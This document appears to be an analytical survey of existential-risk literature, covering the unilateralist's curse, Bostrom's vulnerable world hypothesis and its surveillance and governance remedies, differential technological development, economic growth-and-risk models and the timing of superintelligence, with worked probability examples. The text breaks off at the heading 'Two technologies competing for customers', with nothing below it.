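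The probability p that any one actor thinks the act worthwhile depends on how bad the act is. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor estimates the act's value with a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, p is 16 per cent, and with four actors the odds are about even that at least one will think the act worthwhile. At three standard deviations below zero, it takes about 500 actors to reach the same odds. The curse is therefore strongest for acts that are only mildly harmful, and well-meaning people are likely to cause a catastrophe only if very many of them have the means or the harm is hard to foresee.

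Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin wanted something to hunt, so he wasn't quite the selfless actor of the model, but the result was the same as in the model.

### What independence assumes

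Errors are independent if one actor's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Real experts read the same papers and may make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but also makes requiring agreement less effective. Suppose the evidence is misleading one time in ten, that each actor then has a 50 per cent chance of misjudging the act, and that nobody errs the rest of the time. Each actor is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead is 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if their errors were independent. Requiring two to agree barely lowers that chance, because whatever misled one actor has probably misled several.

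The formula also assumes that actors learn nothing from each other. Someone who notices that nine competent colleagues have all held back has good reason to doubt their own judgement. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same issue in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimate.

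Bostrom and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call the principle of conformity. People who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. If they can't talk to each other, each can require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. In a version of the model where true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of one, an actor should go ahead at any estimate above zero if no one else is able to act. If two actors are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four are, for an estimate above 1.

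Actors can also hand the decision to the group while keeping their own opinions. If five actors each decide for themselves whether to carry out an act whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead, but only a 3 per cent chance that a majority would vote for it. Even letting the tallest person decide, a rule the paper discusses as an illustration, would reduce the chance of the act going ahead to 16 per cent.

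It is harder to say who should vote. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the capability because they thought it was a bad idea, as well as bystanders who would suffer. National laws have a related weakness. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the governments become the independent actors, and the most permissive one decides for everyone.

### When one refusal is enough

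By the same mathematics, a good plan is more likely to be wrongly blocked when everyone has to agree to it. If ten governments must all approve a beneficial plan and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the plan will fail about 40 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may come from an honest misjudgement of the common good.

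Rules that require less than unanimous agreement can also block good acts, particularly ones that few people recognise as good. Suppose each of ten actors has a 20 per cent chance of seeing the merit of a valuable act. The act happens 89 per cent of the time if anyone can go ahead alone, 62 per cent of the time if two must agree, and less than 1 per cent of the time if six must agree.

Critics think history contains many such cases. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes the original paper's admission that the principle of conformity does poorly when tested against history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them.

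Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. They add that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that if scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse may have helped by offsetting this, but that this excuse is weaker now that science rewards originality. These replies are reasonable, but nobody in the exchange counts cases, so the historical balance remains uncertain. Whether a society should tolerate mavericks also depends heavily on whether it can undo their mistakes. It can accept many foolish publications for the sake of a few brave ones, but it can't accept the release of a deadly virus on the same grounds.

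### A world that is vulnerable by default

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extended the worry from single acts to the whole future of technology. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. If the technological completion conjecture is true and the urn contains a black ball, they will eventually draw it.

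According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

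- States can't monitor people well enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- A great many actors have a wide range of human motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

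Bostrom's best-known example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need material that is very hard to produce. A physicist who discovered the method couldn't persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A government that banned nuclear physics would leave thousands of unemployed physicists wondering why. Somebody would eventually work out the method and tell others, and people would start destroying cities.

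He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 of them. If only 10,000 specialists could use the weapon, and they were no more dangerous than anyone else, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them belonged to the residual. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, except that there the actor causes harm by mistake rather than out of malice.

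Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Bostrom's example | How the harm comes about | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | A few malicious people can each cause mass destruction | Policing that stops them beforehand, in every country |
| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | Powerful states gain by attacking before a rival does | Global governance that can restrain states |
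| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | Millions of people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Regulation, and governance that makes every state apply it |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | People use a technology in good faith, unaware that it is disastrous | Better risk assessment, if people act on it |

The strangelet case, in which a physics experiment converts the Earth into a different form of matter, fits the rest of the theory badly. Bostrom stipulates that in a Type 0 case like this one, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition wouldn't help much, because a world government could make the same mistake as a laboratory. His argument for stronger institutions depends almost entirely on the other three cases.

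### What would remove the default, and at what cost

Bostrom argues that devastation follows only if development continues and the default condition persists, so people could in principle avoid it by changing either. He doesn't predict that it will happen. He thinks halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but that avoiding a few especially dangerous lines of research makes sense.

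He also doubts that changing people's motives would achieve much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. He argues that nobody knows whether such a technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so nobody knows whether devastating civilisation would take thousands of attackers or just one. Halving the number of attackers would prevent disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the original number was barely enough.

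That leaves the two remedies he takes most seriously, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Policing would have to stop almost every attempt. If 8,000 people each tried to release a weapon that could devastate civilisation by itself, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still let about eight through. To keep the chance of one or more successes below 1 per cent, the system could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

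Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to human officers, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. He also thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

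Global governance would be necessary because one uncooperative state could provide a safe haven. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of complying with an agreement, there would be only a 14 per cent chance that all of them complied. A purely voluntary system would probably fail, so Bostrom's remedy requires an institution or dominant power that can compel states to take part.

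Bostrom admits that these remedies could be terrible. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everybody else timid and conventional. If a world government adopted a bad ideology, nobody could try an alternative elsewhere and show that it worked better. The two remedies can also work against each other. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their citizens, so stronger control at home could make a "safe first strike" more likely.

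His main reply is that a government can't build a reliable surveillance system in the few days between a dangerous publication and its first use, and negotiations between states can take decades. So he considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. To make abuse harder, any use could require the consent of several independent bodies, and officials could see only the information they needed. He also suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. But he quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

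More limited measures would cost much less. Governments could screen staff in certain laboratories, for example, or let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Bostrom supports such measures but thinks they would protect against only some of the dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

### Whether surveillance would create more enemies

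In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could enlarge the group it is supposed to stop. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy civilisation. Creeping surveillance would then produce more such people, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. Ćirković names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion.

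A novel is poor evidence for how often this happens, and Ćirković offers no estimate. How many new attackers it would take to cancel the benefit of surveillance depends on how many attacks surveillance stops. If it stops 30 per cent, 43 per cent more attackers would be enough. If it stops 99.9 per cent, there would have to be a thousand times as many. The objection is therefore strongest against partial surveillance, which governments would probably have for many years before they had anything like the panopticon.

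Ćirković presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's programme. He thinks some critics have misread Bostrom, whose proposed measures become more intrusive only in proportion to the threat. He also accepts that something like the panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky world.

### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis, like the completion conjecture, has no deadline, so no period of safety can refute it. Past safety is also weak evidence against it. Suppose people have made a thousand important inventions and none was a black ball. At the 95 per cent confidence level, this is compatible with a rate as high as about three black balls per thousand inventions, and at that rate the next thousand would very likely include at least one. The calculation assumes that future inventions resemble past ones, which they may not.

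Bostrom says that humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck, and Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That position is defensible, but it doesn't tell a government how much liberty its citizens should give up. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) warns that many improbable disasters could each seem to demand drastic action. Before acting on one of them, people need defensible bounds on its probability and impact, and they need to look for other hypotheses that deserve as much concern.

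Another critique, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we needn't assume technology will keep developing. The rarity of such people offers much less protection if one attacker can devastate civilisation than if it takes hundreds, since even one person in a billion is about eight people worldwide. The second point does not contradict the hypothesis, which applies only if development continues.

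Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares these researchers to a mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every detail of every part. Such a map would make the hypothesis easier to assess, and Bostrom accepts that people may get clues about a technology before they develop it. But the map would also help anyone who wanted to build the most dangerous inventions. If many researchers had copies, the unilateralist's curse would apply, because only one of them would have to publish the map.

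### Whether defence could keep up

Better defences might make much of this control unnecessary, because they can protect people without anyone watching what they do at home. Bostrom supports differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. His examples include air filters and systems that detect disease outbreaks. He considers a vulnerability closed once people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost.

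*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers this approach for a world in which governments regulate artificial intelligence only lightly. It argues that threats of retaliation would not work there, so people would need a defence against each offensive technology. If there were twenty such technologies and each defence independently had a 95 per cent chance of arriving in time, the chance of all twenty arriving in time would be only 36 per cent. The agenda leaves open whether the strategy is viable and whether it could lead to a stable world with many centres of power. It also treats surveillance as a possible supplement, and suggests that using AI monitors and regularly wiping their memories could protect privacy.

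Bostrom replies that faster defence gains time but can't solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage even at technological maturity. He suspects this may be true of nuclear explosions, for which there may be no protective technology. But clean air and early detection could plausibly do a great deal against a new virus. Whether faster defence is enough therefore probably depends on the weapon. Where a defence is possible but arrives ten years after the weapon, rules would have to prevent the weapon's use in the meantime.

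## Models of the order in which technologies arrive

Even if people will eventually have both a weapon and the defence against it, the order in which they get them can matter. If the weapon comes first, people have to live through the years without the defence, and something may happen in those years that nobody can undo. The order can also affect who is powerful when the next technology arrives, and so who makes the rules for it.

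Simple models help show how much the order in which technologies arrive could matter. Most of their probabilities are assumed, so they are more useful for showing what that effect depends on than for making predictions.

### What a gap costs

Suppose a dangerous technology adds a 0.5 per cent chance of irreversible disaster every year until a protective technology arrives and removes the danger. If the gap lasts T years, the chance of surviving it is

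S = (1 − 0.005)ᵀ.

A 40-year gap between the weapon and the defence reduces the probability of survival by about 18 per cent, and a 20-year gap reduces it by about 9.5 per cent. If the defence comes first, there is no gap and no reduction. Bringing the defence forward by 20 years helps exactly as much as delaying the weapon by 20 years. Delaying both by 20 years makes no difference, because the gap is still 40 years.

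The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point about progress in general, in a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with that of 1900, he writes, the nineteenth century would have been much more fun, but in the long run all the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. This assumes that the outcome doesn't also depend on how much time passes. Delaying everything would give governments more time to improve if they are slowly getting wiser for reasons unrelated to technology, but it would also prolong any risk from existing weapons or asteroids.

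The model also assumes that the defence works completely. If it removes only nine-tenths of the danger, a risk of 0.05 per cent a year remains. The chance of disaster is then 39 per cent over a thousand years and approaches certainty after that, so shortening the gap would mostly postpone the disaster. The order affects whether civilisation survives indefinitely only if the yearly risk ends or shrinks fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

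The order in which technologies arrive can have lasting effects even without a disaster. According to Sandberg, an early technology attracts investment, sets technical standards and gains users whom later rivals struggle to win over. It can also shape public attitudes and the regulations that later technologies face. Suppose that whichever country leads when a new surveillance technology arrives can make its own political system permanent, and that the lead changes hands every thirty years or so. A thirty-year delay would then make a different country's system permanent, and a calculation of survival probabilities would not include that difference.

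### Facing two dangers or one

Some technologies might be dangerous to introduce but remove other dangers once they are safely in place. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people should want superintelligence (a machine intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He expected superintelligence to speed up the development of defences against dangerous self-replicating nanomachines, but nanotechnology to do little to make superintelligence safer. He returned to the argument in *Superintelligence*.

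Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation when people introduce them, and that superintelligence, if people survive it, removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent.

The obvious reply is that waiting would give people time to make superintelligence safer. Let a be the risk from superintelligence if it comes first, b the risk from nanotechnology, and a′ the risk from superintelligence if it comes second. Waiting improves the odds only if

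(1 − b)(1 − a′) > 1 − a.

If a is 10 per cent and b is 5 per cent, waiting improves the odds only if a′ is below about 5.3 per cent, so the extra time must cut the risk from superintelligence almost in half. If b is also 10 per cent, waiting can't improve the odds, because the total risk would still be 10 per cent even if the extra time made superintelligence perfectly safe.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would remove the other danger. If it only halved the risk from nanotechnology, putting superintelligence first would carry a total risk of 14.5 per cent instead of 10. Sandberg acknowledges that there may be risks that even a superintelligence can't handle, and that it could introduce new ones. The effect of a delay is also hard to predict. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs an argument from the book that society will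 start to prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early takes longer, because it has less technology to build on. Starting sooner could therefore allow more years of preparation, provided people use them.

### How long to wait

People may also be able to choose when to introduce a technology that will remove other dangers. Writers on the subject distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as people remain in some condition, from transition risk, the one-off danger of moving to a new one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. If m is the yearly background danger and P(t) is the risk of launching the technology at time t, the chance of surviving both is

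e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)).

This is highest when the chance of a safe launch is growing at a proportional rate equal to the background danger, m. Before that date, another year of safety work reduces the risk by more than the background danger during that year adds to it.

For example, suppose the launch risk starts at 10 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year. With a background danger of 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait about 23 years, by which time the launch risk will be about 1 per cent. With a background danger of 0.5 per cent they should wait only about seven years, and accept a launch risk of nearly 5 per cent.

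Bostrom himself asks instead which date for launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive, leaving out future generations. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could control ageing. If people then died at the rate young adults do now, they would live about 1,400 years on his newer, lower figure for that rate. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

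In versions of Bostrom's model where people can wait for safety to improve, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. An early launch is favoured when safety improves very fast, because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Valuing future years less, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, makes the best delays longer. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

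These delays are short largely because Bostrom counts the survival of individual people rather than that of civilisation. People with an average of 40 years left to live have a yearly chance of dying of about 2.5 per cent, many times higher than most estimates of the yearly danger to civilisation. On Bostrom's assumptions, a launch risk of 10 per cent that falls by a tenth each year would justify launching at once. Someone trying to protect civilisation from a background danger of 0.1 per cent a year would wait 23 years to launch the same technology.

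Bostrom acknowledges the limitation in his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says that he originally planned to analyse the date that minimises existential risk as well, but set this aside for future work that "might never get done". In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

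### Differential technological development

Followers of the Chinese philosopher Mozi, in the Warring States period, tried to discourage wars of conquest by teaching threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg thinks this may be the earliest attempt to speed up one technology to reduce the harm from another. Bostrom's 2002 paper turned the idea into a general strategy, differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce risks from nature or from other technologies.

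He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it to attack. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered work neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless it happens in countries "we identify as responsible". That exception would be hard to apply fairly, since most governments would consider their own country responsible.

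Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022) defined the strategy more narrowly in *Differential technology development*, as changing the relative timing of technologies so that one reduces the risk from another. A better painkiller is a beneficial technology in Bostrom's sense, but it would matter to this version only if it made some other technology safer. When the paper appeared in a journal, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) renamed the approach *Risk-sensitive innovation*. They argue that it requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and conclude that both are sometimes possible.

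Sandberg, a co-author, divides the protective technologies into three types. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as when engineers fit a coal plant with carbon capture equipment. Defensive technologies protect people from the danger without changing it, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as when a country gets its electricity from solar panels instead of coal.

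Permissive action links, a safety technology for nuclear weapons, are locks that prevent a warhead from detonating until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer can't use it. The United States began introducing them in the 1960s, more than fifteen years after it built its first bombs. According to Sandberg, the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them fully even after they became mandatory, and may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

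The gap in the model therefore ends when people use a protective technology properly, which may be long after somebody invents it. Security engineers have a rule that protection should be designed into a system from the start, because by the time a safety device is added later, people have already designed equipment and formed habits without it. This is a good reason to develop safety technologies early, but the locks also needed officers who were willing to use them.

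In encryption, people are trying to develop the defence before the attack. Large quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so the American National Security Agency, Google and others are working on replacements before such computers exist. They need a long head start because a spy can store intercepted messages today and decrypt them later. To protect a message that must stay secret for twenty years, the sender needs the new encryption twenty years before anyone has such a computer.

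Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related strategy called "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The d stands mainly for defensive. He wants to speed up technologies that make attacks harder without putting a central authority in charge, such as air filtration, secure software and tools that help the public check claims online. An air filter protects everyone in the building, so nobody has to decide which countries or people are responsible enough to have it. The strategy therefore avoids the problem with Bostrom's exception, and Buterin hopes it can also make a powerful world government unnecessary.

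In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted that defences against very capable AI might not arrive in time. He suggested holding developers and users legally liable for harm and, if that were not enough, building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two.

### Whether growth brings safety with it

Differential technological development assumes that somebody has to arrange for protective technologies to arrive. Economists have studied whether societies will pay for safety on their own as they get richer. In 2016 the economist Charles Jones published a "Russian roulette" model, in which developing a new technology always carries a small chance of catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the main mechanism: as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, while staying alive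 becomes more valuable. A rich enough society therefore moves resources from growth to safety.

How strongly it does so depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and welfare has an upper limit.

Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2024. Suppose an AI lets consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and growth stops when people switch it off. Suppose a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. A planner who maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the final level of welfare will run the AI for 40 years if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 1. The total risk of extinction is then 33 per cent. If γ is 2,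 the planner will switch the AI off after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. So a modest disagreement about the value of wealth can matter more than a large disagreement about the danger. Bostrom notes that people should accept much more risk in this model if the AI reduces ordinary mortality.

Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first but could get people through this period sooner. He added that if larger economies are much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

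The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) begins with a simpler case that has no safety policy. The yearly danger depends only on the current level of technology, and people pass through every level in turn. The total risk at each level is the yearly danger multiplied by the time people spend there, so moving faster reduces it. If people spend 100 years at levels with a yearly danger of 0.2 per cent, their chance of disaster is 18 per cent. If they pass through the same levels twice as fast, it is 9.5 per cent.

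This is consistent with the gap model, where delaying both technologies equally changes nothing, because a delay before the gap opens moves the gap without changing its length. Slowing all research makes the gap longer, and speeding it up makes the gap shorter. If every field works at half speed, a 20-year gap becomes 40 years. If all research pauses for ten years after the weapon arrives but before the defence does, the gap becomes ten years longer. Someone who wants to slow technology down for safety therefore has to consider which technologies people already have.

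Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. People consume a fraction x of what their technology level A would allow, and the yearly danger is

δ = kA^α x^β,

where k is a constant, β is greater than 1 and α lies between 0 and β. Better technology raises the danger if policy stays the same, but a society can always reduce the danger by keeping its old level of consumption and spending the gains on safety. At first the planner sacrifices nothing, and the danger rises. Later the future is worth more and consumption matters less at the margin, so the planner reduces x and the danger falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

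In the illustration, γ is 1.5 and the danger today is 0.1 per cent a year. The danger peaks at a little under 0.2 per cent a year about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving for good is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, the danger declines by 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

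These results apply only when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology can accelerate. The danger at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of the other technology. If A grows more slowly than 1 + t, for example as its square root, the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If A grows faster, for example as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Speeding up all technology can therefore be safer, while speeding up only the dangerous technology can make catastrophe certain, which is the main claim of differential technological development.

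The danger may also come from developing new technologies rather than having them. If doubling the pace of research doubles the yearly danger, the total danger stays the same, because the research takes half as long. If it quadruples the yearly danger, the total doubles. Good safety policy makes acceleration less risky in this version of the model. But this depends partly on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as testing a city's sewage for new diseases, rather than protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

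Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version of December 2025 concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and could easily be high. A small model shows why. Suppose existing technology poses a danger of s a year and new experiments add cv² a year when research moves at speed v. Each step takes 1/v years, so the risk per step is

s/v + cv,

which is lowest when v = √(s/c). More dangerous experiments lower the best speed but never reduce it to zero. In a passage that *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the same of their own model, where the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger at all.

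### What the growth models assume about policy

One commenter in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online discussion, objects that stopping technological development could be better if the danger is low today and would be very high at its peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that a stagnant world with any constant danger must eventually suffer a catastrophe. This is true, but it may take a long time. At 0.01 per cent a year, such a world would take about 4,300 years to accumulate the 35 per cent risk in their illustration. Someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years could reasonably prefer to stop.

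A more serious problem is that the models assume a single planner and so leave out rivalry. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, a commenter points out that states may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Extra wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing developers of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. They find that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology, because these affect how developers divide their efforts between speed and safety.

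The planner also has to notice the danger in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers AI systems whose values become locked in, meaning that nobody can change them afterwards. If this happens before people realise that growth is increasing the risk, they may never take the safety measures that the Kuznets curve depends on. People therefore have to understand the danger before the technology arrives, because greater wealth wouldn't help them if they learned of it too late.

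Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their results, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe. They still think a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting before a general slowdown made people safer. Their model supports this, but it doesn't show how likely such a failure is. They also say their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous technologies, because in their model faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

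### Whether anyone can choose the order

To change the order for the better, people have to know which technologies are dangerous. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar waves. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of it to design a stealth bomber.

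Mistakes like these make the strategy less valuable, but not necessarily worthless. Suppose a funder shortens a gap by ten years if it supports the right technology and lengthens it by ten years if it supports the wrong one. If the funder is right 60 per cent of the time, the average gain is two years, and if it is right half the time, the average gain is zero. Sandberg thinks people can judge a technology better when the danger comes from one of its defining features. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so they could foresee what a nuclear bomb would do before anyone built one. Judgement is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, because people can learn from earlier versions.

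Many technologies speed up both a weapon and the defence against it. Betz notes that improving human intelligence could help people learn to control a superintelligence, but could also help them build one sooner. If a project brings the defence forward by five years and the weapon by three, it shortens the gap between the weapon's arrival and the defence's by two years. If it brings the weapon forward by six, it lengthens the gap. A funder therefore has to estimate both effects, and for general-purpose technologies such as computers the estimate may be little better than a guess.

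In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejects the argument that cutting funds for a dangerous field is futile because researchers elsewhere would do the work anyway. He observes that scientists hardly ever call extra funding futile, though the same argument should apply, and suggests that self-interest may explain the difference. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the whole world. A country that expects others to develop it anyway may as well take the benefit. But if several countries reason this way, they may all get the technology years earlier than they would have otherwise, perhaps before a defence against it is ready.

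Speeding up a protective technology is probably easier than holding back a dangerous one, because a ban fails if one capable group ignores it, while a useful project can succeed with a single willing funder. Sandberg describes this as the unilateralist's curse turned into a blessing. People also resist new funding less than cuts. The best-known accelerated projects are discouraging, however, because they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and were motivated by military rivalry. Sandberg estimates that two of them, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each brought their goal forward by a decade or more.

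Solar power is a more encouraging case. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number sold, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90 per cent. If total sales keep doubling every three years, a government that pays for one extra doubling at the start brings every later price forward by three years. It has to act early, because an extra doubling means buying as many modules as the industry has already sold. If a defence against the imaginary weapon followed the same pattern, an extra early doubling would shorten a 40-year gap by three years and raise the chance of survival by about 1.2 percentage points.

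## Models and experiments on the role of chance

Solar modules get cheaper as people buy more of them, and this kind of feedback can also turn an accident into a lasting advantage. If the first few customers happen to choose one design, it may become cheaper or more useful and so attract the next customers. Without such feedback, early accidents usually cancel out.

Luck can affect which capability people obtain first, which design they adopt for it and who controls its use. The technological completion conjecture implies only that luck in the order of discovery eventually stops affecting what people can do. It gives no reason to think that the effects of luck on designs and governments will also disappear.

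### Drawing balls from an urn

The simplest model of this feedback is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is two in three. The order of the colours doesn't affect how likely a sequence is. The chance of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or one in twelve, and the chance of blue, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also one in twelve. In general, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing exactly k reds is

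P(k) = 1/(n + 1).

After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is therefore equally likely. If the drawing continues, the share of red balls in each run settles at some value between 0 and 1, with no value more likely than another. Someone who saw only one urn, which had settled at 83 per cent red, might look for an advantage that red had over blue, even though it had none.

The early draws matter most. The first draw moves the share of red from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33 per cent, and the colour drawn first has a 75 per cent chance of being the majority in the long run. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, a single draw moves the share by about 0.05 percentage points.

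Chance also matters much less if the urn starts with more balls. With 100 of each colour, the final share of red will be between 43 and 57 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. A society with a large stock of existing machines, laws and habits probably behaves more like this urn than like one that starts with two balls.

The result also depends on the strength of the feedback. In Pólya's urn, a colour that makes up 60 per cent of the balls comes up 60 per cent of the time. If the draws exaggerated leads, so that this colour came up 70 per cent of the time, one colour would eventually take over almost completely. If the draws reduced leads, so that it came up only 55 per cent of the time, the urn would drift back towards an even split, and early accidents would have no lasting effect.

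### Two technologies competing for customers

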